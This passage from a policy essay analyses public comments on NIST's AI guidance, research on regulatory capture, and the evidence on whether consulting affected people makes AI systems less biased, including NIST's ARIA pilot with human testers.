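But their method can't easily detect information capture. The theory is about volume, and comparing comments of equal length removes any advantage companies get from writing longer ones. The method also counts trade associations as a separate group, although many write for companies. The associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write about their own experience and leave the legal argument to their associations. If so, industry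 as a whole supplies more evidence than the "business" row shows.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of useful evidence. If the bank told NIST that its speech recogniser failed 4% of fluent callers and 40% of callers who stammer, it would have no outside source to cite, but NIST would learn more from those two numbers than from ten references to well-known papers. Citations matter more for an outside group that has to rely on published work because it has no test results of its own.

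Another concern is that organisations mainly cite their own work. About half of business comments did this at least once, but Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between businesses and other groups. Just 38 commenters accounted for 55% of all self-citations: 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. An agency that wants independent evidence should therefore check who produced each source, whatever type of group sent the comment.

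When businesses cited their own research papers, 64% were preprints, which have not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. This is weak evidence that companies are passing off poor research, because the business figure comes from only 117 citations and AI researchers of all kinds routinely use preprints.

### What governments did with the answers

Aaronson and Moreno looked for evidence that the three governments had used the comments they received. On 21 March 2024, six days before the comment period closed, the head of NTIA said in a speech that the agency had "listened to concerns". In its final report that July, NTIA mentioned seeking comments but did not show how they had influenced the report. *Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson 2025), an earlier study of the American response to comments on AI, concluded, as its title suggests, that the government was unresponsive.

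Colombia published its final AI roadmap six days after comments closed. Officials said the comments had improved it, and later told Aaronson and Moreno that staff had analysed them carefully and incorporated relevant contributions. Aaronson and Moreno found that the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not identify any changes that came from the public.

Australia's government responded to comments much better. Five months after its consultation closed, it published an interim response that described what it had heard and matched public concerns to planned actions. For example, several submissions had asked for specialist oversight, and the government planned a temporary expert group to design safeguards for AI. It also responded to suggestions in particular submissions, including one from the software company Salesforce and one from an anonymous individual.

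Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless give all three countries the same rating. They added two steps to the IAP2 scale, "acknowledge" and "responsive", and found that each government had acknowledged the public without being responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, because people who commented there could at least find out what the government had heard and what it planned to do. This is most of what the "consult" step promises. However, the expert group was temporary, and the government planned only to consider safeguards, which falls short of putting them into law.

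### The AI Action Plan consultation

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. The White House later said it had received more than 10,000 comments.

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) analysed organisations' submissions and found that companies broadly supported American leadership in AI and light regulation, but disagreed about much else. Civil society groups put more emphasis on trust, accountability and reducing risks. Tech Brew (2025) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all framed their proposals in terms of national security. It counted 22 uses of the word "freedom" in OpenAI's 15-page submission, which mostly asked for lighter regulation.

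Some respondents were more interested in how the government would write the plan. The National Conference of State Legislatures asked the administration to consult a bipartisan group of state legislators, Government Technology reported. The Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, wanted officials to define AI clearly and to choose measures of success before making policy.

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the letters with the finished plan. It used topic modelling, in which software identifies the subjects covered in a large set of documents by grouping words that tend to appear together. Individuals expressed strong concerns about how AI would affect people's lives, while other groups wrote more about developing the technology. The plan mainly covered the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and gave less space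 to individuals' concerns.

A match between topics is weak evidence that companies shaped the plan, because people who write about the same topic can want opposite things. For example, one commenter may want more data centres and another may want to stop them. The administration had also set some of its priorities before it read the comments. Tech Brew noted that it was already committed to American leadership in AI and to sparing businesses unnecessary burdens. Trump's order of January 2025 had already called for AI free from "ideological bias", so that theme can't have originated in the comments.

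The administration may even have influenced the letters. Companies could read the January order before they wrote, and their lobbyists had reason to describe what the companies already wanted in the administration's preferred language. The plan and the letters would then look alike even if no letter had changed the plan.

For the same reason, counting topics can't show whether any commenter asked the White House to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. Given the January order, officials could easily have thought of this themselves.

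The results for individuals are more informative. If many people raise a concern and the plan contains little about it, they evidently didn't get much of what they wanted, whatever the reason. Their letters may have prevented something they would have liked even less, but comparing topics would not show that.

### Why influence is hard to measure

If a company asks NIST to delete a recommendation and the final text doesn't contain it, the company's comment may not be the reason. Staff may already have decided to delete the recommendation, another commenter may have made a better argument, or a senior official may have ordered the change. To know what the company's comment achieved, a researcher would need to know what NIST would have written without it, and nobody can observe that.

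To judge whether comments mattered, researchers usually compare the draft policy with the final version. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* treats it as possible evidence of influence when a draft omits a concern, activists raise it, and the final policy addresses it. In a random sample of 182 federal rulemakings, tribal governments and community groups from affected areas were among the organisations least likely to get the policy changes they asked for. A companion chapter, *Policy Influence*, describes a similar method, in which researchers read a sample of rules and record whether each coalition of commenters got the outcome it wanted.

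This method is better than counting topics because it compares specific requests with specific changes. *When Will They Listen?* examines 12 major federal rules and finds that agencies made changes on 42% of the 708 issues that commenters raised. Agencies made changes more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer language, and considerably less often when commenters wanted a different policy. But the agency also chooses what goes into the draft, which can distort the results. The paper warns that an agency may propose more than it wants so that it can give some up and look responsive. For example, an agency that wants companies to report error rates for four groups could propose six, then drop two after industry complains. A researcher would record this as a success for industry, although the agency got what it wanted.

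Comparing drafts can also miss influence. If staff leave out a strong recommendation because they expect companies to object, the companies have influenced the guidance before anyone comments, but the drafts show no change. The same happens if a civil rights group persuades NIST to keep a line that companies want to delete.

Agencies' own statements do not reliably show whether comments changed a rule. Love (2026), in *Hearing, not heeding*, analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. Agencies explain their reasoning for a rule in a preamble, which often cites particular comments. Love used software to track changes in the binding text separately from the preamble, and found that about two-thirds of these citations had no responsive change in the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build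 a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy.

Being cited is therefore a poor sign that commenters got what they wanted. The other third of the citations do not necessarily show influence either, since the agency might have made some of those changes anyway.

Findings differ on how much businesses gain from commenting. According to Tran and colleagues, early research found little evidence that businesses had disproportionate influence on rules, but later research with more data found that they did. Political scientist Daniel Carpenter and co-authors studied more than 800 actions that seven agencies took under the Dodd-Frank Act, the law Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. They compared proposed and final regulations and collected data on the wealth, lobbying and political spending of the organisations that commented. The title of The Regulatory Review's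 article on the study, *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen*, indicates that wealthier organisations had more influence. Some of their advantage may come from sending better comments, since they can hire better lawyers and analysts.

NIST could make its record much easier to interpret. Before reading the comments on a draft, staff could list the changes they already planned to make. After revising the draft, they could publish that list along with their reasons for the other changes. NIST gave some such reasons for SP 1270. Because agencies like to appear responsive, a list written beforehand would be more convincing than an explanation written afterwards.

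### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry comes to dominate the agency that is supposed to oversee it. The economist George Stigler, who formalised the theory, argued that regulation is normally "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. *Law Proofing the Future (2026)* quotes Stigler and says capture is more likely in AI because the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. It adds that this does not make all regulation futile or harmful.

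NIST doesn't regulate anyone, so the theory applies to it only by analogy. But a company can benefit if NIST's guidance leaves out a test the company would rather not run, or if legislators accept voluntary guidance as a reason not to pass a law.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence US policy on AI. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems the government works on. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned managing the information that officials receive. Seven mentioned the media, and seven mentioned "cultural capture through status", in which officials defer to industry figures who have prestige.

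These are experts' impressions, and 17 interviews can't show how often companies do each of these things or how well they work. The interviews do suggest that studying comments alone will miss much of what companies do, because an agency usually sets its agenda before it asks for comments. Wei and colleagues recommend that the government develop more technical expertise of its own, so that officials depend less on companies to explain the technology.

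In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. One of the most common was companies disregarding existing laws. The most frequent argument for resisting rules, found in 16% of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Some of the mechanisms are relevant to NIST, such as consortia that set standards without other stakeholders, and governments that repeat industry's view of a problem while giving other views less weight.

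The count of 249 is easy to misread because of how the researchers chose the 100 articles. They took 25 from a collection already about regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters articles from the periods around three international AI summits, when companies and governments were making many public statements about AI. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set and 3% of the second.

Birhane and colleagues also define a mechanism broadly. Their definition includes hyping a technology and complaining publicly about unfair rules, which companies can do without changing any official's mind. Two readers judged which mechanisms appeared in each article. They at first agreed completely on 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanism in common on 35, then discussed their differences and settled on a final set. Birhane and colleagues state that their results do not show a causal effect on regulation.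 Their list is most useful as a guide to what an investigator should look for.

Nobody has shown that companies captured NIST's work on AI. The AI RMF is voluntary, which suits companies, but Congress required it to be, so this isn't evidence that companies won it by commenting. As Tran and colleagues note, Carpenter argues that a rule can match one group's preferences without this establishing capture. A better place to look would be NIST's unexplained decision to stop asking companies to plan a response to every risk on their list. NIST's internal records might show who asked for the change, though an investigator would also have to consider whether planning for every risk was simply impractical.

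### What carries over to voluntary guidance

The findings about who takes part probably apply well to NIST, because writing a long comment takes the same time and expertise whether the result is a binding rule or a voluntary framework. Tran and colleagues also chose dockets that had led to documents such as guidance and reports, so their sample is closer to NIST's work than the samples in studies of rules. Influence is just as hard to prove at NIST.

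Love's two-thirds figure doesn't apply to the AI RMF. Agencies cite comments in their rules partly to satisfy a legal duty to respond, which NIST doesn't have for the AI RMF. If NIST never mentions a comment, staff may have ignored it or used it in the next draft.

NIST can reject a suggestion without giving a reason, but it can also accept a good one more easily than an agency writing a rule can. An agency that changes a proposed rule too much may have to start another round of comment or risk a lawsuit, while NIST can revise its guidance at any time.

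Voluntary guidance also gives companies influence that they don't have over a binding rule. They can stop using the AI RMF if they dislike it, and NIST knows this when it writes. A bank can credibly tell NIST that it won't follow a recommendation to test separately for every group of callers, but the callers can't make a similar threat because they don't use the framework. A voluntary document may therefore favour companies even if NIST reads every comment with equal care.

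On the other hand, companies have less reason to try to influence guidance they can ignore. Banks and other interested groups spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to change the Dodd-Frank regulations, and there is no sign of anything comparable over the AI RMF. The results from financial regulation may therefore exaggerate how hard companies try to influence NIST. Companies will have more reason to try if more states write NIST's guidance into law, as Texas has.

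Timing probably matters in both settings. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski argue that agencies are usually most open to alternatives, and most in need of outside information, before they publish a proposed rule. The Berkeley researchers' early request to NIST succeeded and their late one failed, which fits this argument, but two requests can't establish a pattern. Groups that don't follow NIST's work are especially likely to miss an early call. Still, a disability-rights group with time for only one comment would probably do better to answer a request for information or a concept note than to wait for a polished draft.

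## Does involving affected people make AI less biased?

Even if NIST takes a comment seriously and companies follow its advice to consult the people their systems affect, the systems might not become less biased. Researchers have fairly good evidence that affected people can find problems in AI systems, but much less that the systems treat people better afterwards, partly because most studies stop once participants have reported what they found.

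### From knowing about a failure to fixing it

Supporters of participation argue, roughly, that it makes AI systems less biased because affected people know about failures developers miss, consulting them collects this knowledge, and the people in charge act on it. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

| Step in the argument | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- |
| Affected people know about failures that developers miss | Both groups examine the same system separately, and someone compares their lists |
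| Consultation collects that knowledge | Researchers count how many known faults participants report, including faults planted on purpose |
| Those in charge act on it | A record of what participants asked for and what the developer changed |
| The system is less biased | The same measure of bias before and after, ideally alongside a similar system developed without participation |

Callers who stammer may know exactly why a bank's telephone line hangs up on them, but their knowledge helps only if the bank asks them, its engineers change the software, and the change works. A developer can act in good faith on an accurate complaint and still not improve the software.

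### What participants find

In *Queering the Audits* (2026), 16 people recruited from one conference examined four case studies for harms to queer communities. The cases were based on existing AI systems, but participants did not test the systems themselves. The harms they identified match patterns in earlier research, which suggests that the harms are real but also that experts could have found them by reading that research. The researchers acknowledge that, because they did not run a conventional technical audit of the same systems, they can't show that participants found anything such an audit would miss.

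In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, paying 21 people £40 each to examine a search engine in three workshops. Participants compared a simple keyword ranking with one from a neural model that judges meaning. The researchers had manipulated one set of results. Participants described many ways in which rankings could mislead people or misrepresent groups, but they didn't detect the manipulation. The neural model's results looked so competent that people stopped checking them closely. A fluent chatbot is also likely to make people less suspicious, so any consultation about modern AI could miss problems in the same way.

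Non-specialists can do well at spotting bias when they have suitable tools. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, gave a fairness assessment tool to 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers, and most of them identified the most disadvantaged group. The time a person spent on the task was the only significant predictor of success. But a tool that already compares groups completes part of the task for its users, and it wouldn't help them notice a group missing from the comparison.

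Taking part can also change the participants. Four months after people used *WeAudit* (2025), a system for examining AI-generated images, 15 of the 17 who answered a follow-up survey said the experience had changed their awareness of how AI could cause harm. About half of the 17 had since looked for bias in AI they used in daily life. People who found the session memorable were probably more likely to reply. The image generators themselves may be just as biased as before.

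There is less evidence on whether developers act on what they hear. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) mapped 131 participatory AI projects. Participants helped define the problem in 85 projects and evaluate the system in 57, but they took part in training the model in 16 and in developing it in nine. Projects that involved people at several stages are counted at each one. In most of these projects, then, someone else built the system and decided how to turn participants' views into software. The map is incomplete, and it only includes projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions. Projects without one may well give people less influence.

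### Studies that measured bias afterwards

*Explanatory Debiasing* (2025) comes closest to testing the whole argument. It describes a tool that let 35 healthcare experts look for groups that were poorly represented in a model's data, then use their knowledge to guide the creation of extra data. This reduced the imbalance without making the model's predictions less accurate. Because the participants were experts, the study doesn't show what patients would have contributed. More balanced data also doesn't establish that the model treats people more fairly.

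*The Right to AI* (2025) reviews nine participatory projects and reports some encouraging outcomes. When researchers tested one participatory algorithm on historical data, it produced more equitable outcomes than the traditional method, in which people made the decisions. This doesn't show that participation made the difference, because an algorithm designed by experts alone might also have produced more equitable outcomes. The review lists "reduced diagnostic bias" as an outcome of another project, which involved patients and clinicians, but gives no figure.

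*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) measures the effect of feedback directly, by comparing language models trained on ratings from different groups of people. Models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic text than models trained on men's, consistently across seven model architectures. But training on women's ratings of toxicity made no significant difference to how much emotional awareness the models showed. If this holds more widely, developers can't expect that consulting a group about one problem will make a model treat that group better in general.

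These results make the argument plausible but do not prove it. None shows a case in which an affected group reported a failure, a developer fixed it, and the group was then better off than it would have been with expert testing alone.

### NIST's experiment with human testers

NIST had begun building a programme that could have produced some of the missing evidence. It announced Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) in May 2024 to help organisations carry out the "measure" function of the AI RMF. ARIA tests an AI application in three ways. In model testing, evaluators send it a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it as they would in ordinary life. Mark Przybocki, a NIST division chief, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that human testers can reveal impacts "that are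 not known ahead of time".

Five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). NIST used three everyday tasks to stand in for more serious risks. One task was to discuss television series without revealing the plot, which represented keeping private or dangerous information secret. Another was to plan travel, where the risk was confidently stating something false. The third was to plan meals around a user's dietary restrictions, and NIST (2025) told red teamers that this stood in for risks of personalisation "such as harmful bias". The comparison makes some sense, since a meal planner that doesn't account for a nut allergy fails a user whose needs differ from the average.

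Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that ran the online red teaming in September and October 2024, accepted any US resident aged 18 or over, which is unusually open for a NIST project. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that 457 people enrolled. But the organisers particularly invited people with professional expertise, such as AI researchers, lawyers and policymakers, and did not require participants to belong to a group that AI had harmed.

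The pilot's scores, published in *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), draw on the views of 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, along with expert annotators who read the conversations and labelled problems. In 2024 NIST had expected that field tests might eventually involve several thousand people, but it always planned a much smaller pilot.

The table gives the pilot's example scores on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. NIST warns against comparing the applications because each did a different task.

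| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing, users' ratings | Field testing, experts' labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 1.67 | 3.06 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 5.00 | 3.58 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.03 | 3.56 |

The travel planner looked nearly faultless on fixed prompts and somewhat worse once people used it, as supporters of human testing would predict. The meal planner did worse on the fixed prompts, which gave it the highest score in the table, while users were fairly content with it. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that the annotators saw, that the application may handle single automated prompts badly, or that the prompts may not have resembled real use. They also caution that the high scores came from small samples. Users and experts answered different questions, so the gap between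 the last two columns isn't a reliable measure of what users missed.

ARIA's scoring system was designed to cover ten dimensions, including the AI RMF's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, according to Fenwick & West's *NIST Releases Overview of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The pilot scored only one of them, whether an application was valid and reliable, so the results can't show whether any application worked worse for some groups than for others, even though one task was meant to represent bias.

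In October 2024 Humane Intelligence held a second exercise, at a security conference, with testers chosen from the highest scorers in the pilot. This is a sensible way to find people who are good at breaking AI systems, but it doesn't select for experience of being harmed. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes the exercise as part of ARIA and says participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. The results were never published, reportedly for political reasons. In a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), a participant confirmed that the testers' report went unpublished and noted that this was in January 2025, but drew no conclusion from the date. The companies behind the systems may still have learned from the exercise. But it was also meant to assess how useful NIST's Generative AI Profile was to testers,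 and companies that rely on the profile never got to read those findings.

A similar exercise in Singapore, which covered bias across nine countries and their languages, seems to have led to more follow-up. Kennedy and colleagues, who helped organise these events, write that it supplied data for new tests and identified work the government is now pursuing. They don't report whether any model became less biased.

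NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* scheduled the first full evaluation for spring 2025. NIST has since published the pilot report and, on 18 September 2026, a manual for planning evaluations in the same style. By March 2026 NIST was describing ARIA as a source of "resources for organizations to evaluate their systems", which leaves the choice of testers to those organisations.

### Could experts find the same bias faster?

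Engineers can sometimes find bias without meeting the people it affects. Once they have enough recordings of people who stammer, they can measure a speech recogniser's failure rate in a few hours. Software can also try thousands of variations on a prompt, more than any workshop has time to test.

Technical methods can reduce bias as well as find it. *PRIDE* (2025) reports a large and statistically significant drop in language models' measured bias against queer identities after LoRA, a low-compute form of retraining that adjusts a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model. This before-and-after result is clearer than those of most participatory studies. Companies also respond to outside measurement. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that vendors improved their face analysis systems after an audit publicized their disparities.

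But technical fixes are unreliable too. A second method in *PRIDE* had no significant effect, and the successful one overcorrected in one model. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) applied LoRA to two models whose answers differed from those of people in various cultural groups. In one model, the gap shrank by an average of 16.8% for the targeted groups. In the other, the gap grew for four of the five groups, by an average of 13.9% across all five, although that result could be due to chance. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) first trained a language model to detect ableist language, using examples chosen for the purpose, and found its judgments often inconsistent and too critical.

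The contrast between experts and participants is also less sharp than it looks. *PRIDE* measured its improvement partly with WinoQueer, a test based on a survey of LGBTQ+ people. The experts could work quickly because LGBTQ+ people had already been asked what to look for. *PRIDE* concludes that audits involving stakeholders remain essential before a model goes into use, because automated scores miss harms that depend on context.

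The roles can also be reversed, with software searching for bias and people judging what matters. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas* used simulations to find cases of bias in the decisions of AI agents, then asked 500 American adults which cases deserved review first.

Comparing consultation with technical testing directly wouldn't be very difficult. A bank could give two teams the same speech recogniser, budget and deadline. One team would spend part of its budget consulting callers, and the other would spend it all on technical testing. An outsider would then measure how well each version worked for several groups of callers, without telling either team the groups in advance. If the technical team did as well across many such trials, the case for consultation as a way to reduce bias would be much weaker. The technical team would probably do better when the relevant groups are well known and good data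 exist. Consultation seems more likely to help with failures nobody has measured yet.

### Objections to involving people

A company can hold a workshop after it has made every important decision, then cite the workshop as proof that the community approves. Sloane and colleagues' *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) calls such practices "participation-washing". It distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) gives examples of all three. A company that trains a model on people's data without consent or payment is using their participation as work. A one-off focus group is consultation. Participation as justice means a lasting relationship that benefits both sides, in which the community helps decide whether and how to build the model.

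Companies can involve people in design without giving them more power. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), large American companies in the 1970s and 1980s involved office workers in designing technology mainly to improve the products and cut costs, and the workers were very unlikely to gain power from it. Public red teaming can also give a false impression of safety. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), which analysed comments sent to NIST, argues that treating it as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater".

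Consultation can be useful even when the motive is commercial. A bank that wants fewer abandoned calls may still fix its phone line for people who stammer. The better reply is to make claims about participation checkable. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that records how a project recruited people, what they consented to, what it paid them and which decisions they influenced. An outsider could then see whether a workshop came before or after the decision it was meant to inform. Sloane and colleagues aren't against participation either. They want developers to recognise it as work, and suggest a shared database of participatory projects that failed.

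Paying participants partly addresses the objection that consultation burdens small groups. Paying those in the search workshops cost £840 in total, which any bank could afford. But even with payment, a charity with three staff can't immediately add a fourth, and ten banks may all want the same advice from it. It would help if the charity could give the advice once, for example by publishing test recordings that every bank could use.

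Participants are often unrepresentative. Most of the people in the search workshops were students or worked at universities, because the researchers recruited on campus. This matters less when the aim is to find faults, because a single caller who stammers can report that the line hangs up during pauses, whether or not that caller is typical. It matters a great deal when participants are choosing which of two groups should get fewer errors, and a random sample would then be better than a group of conference attendees. The usual alternative is to leave the choice to developers, and as *Which Humans?* (2025) points out, computing researchers haven't been a representative group either.

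Consultation also takes time, and delay can do harm when the existing process is more biased than the new tool would be. *Which Humans?* acknowledges that the wish to use a system widely can conflict with solutions designed around one community. But asking early can save work. In one project in *Participatory AI* (2025), participants rejected automation, so the developers didn't build features nobody wanted. This is one case from supporters of the approach, but it makes sense that changing a plan takes less work than changing a finished product.

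The last objection is that inclusion brings political preferences into AI, a concern connected to the dispute over "ideological bias". The study of feedback from different groups supports this to some extent. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored slightly higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. It is therefore reasonable to worry if a company mostly consults people on the left.

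But excluding the public wouldn't remove the preferences, because a company's own staff and paid raters have them too. The study is a better argument for consulting conservatives as well and publishing who gave the feedback. The objection also applies more to some questions than to others. People with different politics may disagree about which jokes are toxic, but they have much less reason to disagree about whether a telephone line cut someone off.

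### Better results, or a right to a say

Many supporters of participation want it not only to produce better systems but also because they believe people should have a say in decisions that affect them. *Participation in the age of foundation models* reports that some researchers want to learn from participants' expertise, while others want fair procedures or a transfer of power to people who have little. *The Right to AI* argues that affected people should have a say.

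Evidence about bias bears only on the first reason. If the two-team trial showed that technical testing alone made the speech recogniser just as good for callers who stammer, the bank would no longer need to consult them to reduce its error rate. But those callers could still object that nobody had asked them whether a machine should replace the staff who used to answer. Their objection wouldn't depend on the error rate, just as a group's right to vote in a democracy doesn't normally depend on whether its votes improve policy.

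The second reason needs its own defence, and people can reasonably dispute how far it extends. A defendant has a stronger claim to a say than a bank's customer, because the customer can move to another bank but the defendant can't choose a court that doesn't use risk scores. Supporters of the current federal policy can also argue that Americans already have a say over NIST, because they elect the president and Congress that direct it. That is a serious argument about the broad aims of NIST's work, but it is less convincing for details such as how long a telephone line should wait during a pause, which no election will settle.

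The two reasons also call for different kinds of consultation. A company that only wants better results should look for the people who know most about likely failures, and can stop when they have nothing new to report. If people have a right to a say, the company has to hear them even when it expects to learn nothing, and early enough for them to oppose the whole project. NIST's guidance fits the first reason much better. NIST tells organisations to consult affected communities "as necessary", and the testers' task in the pilot was to find faults in applications that companies had already built.
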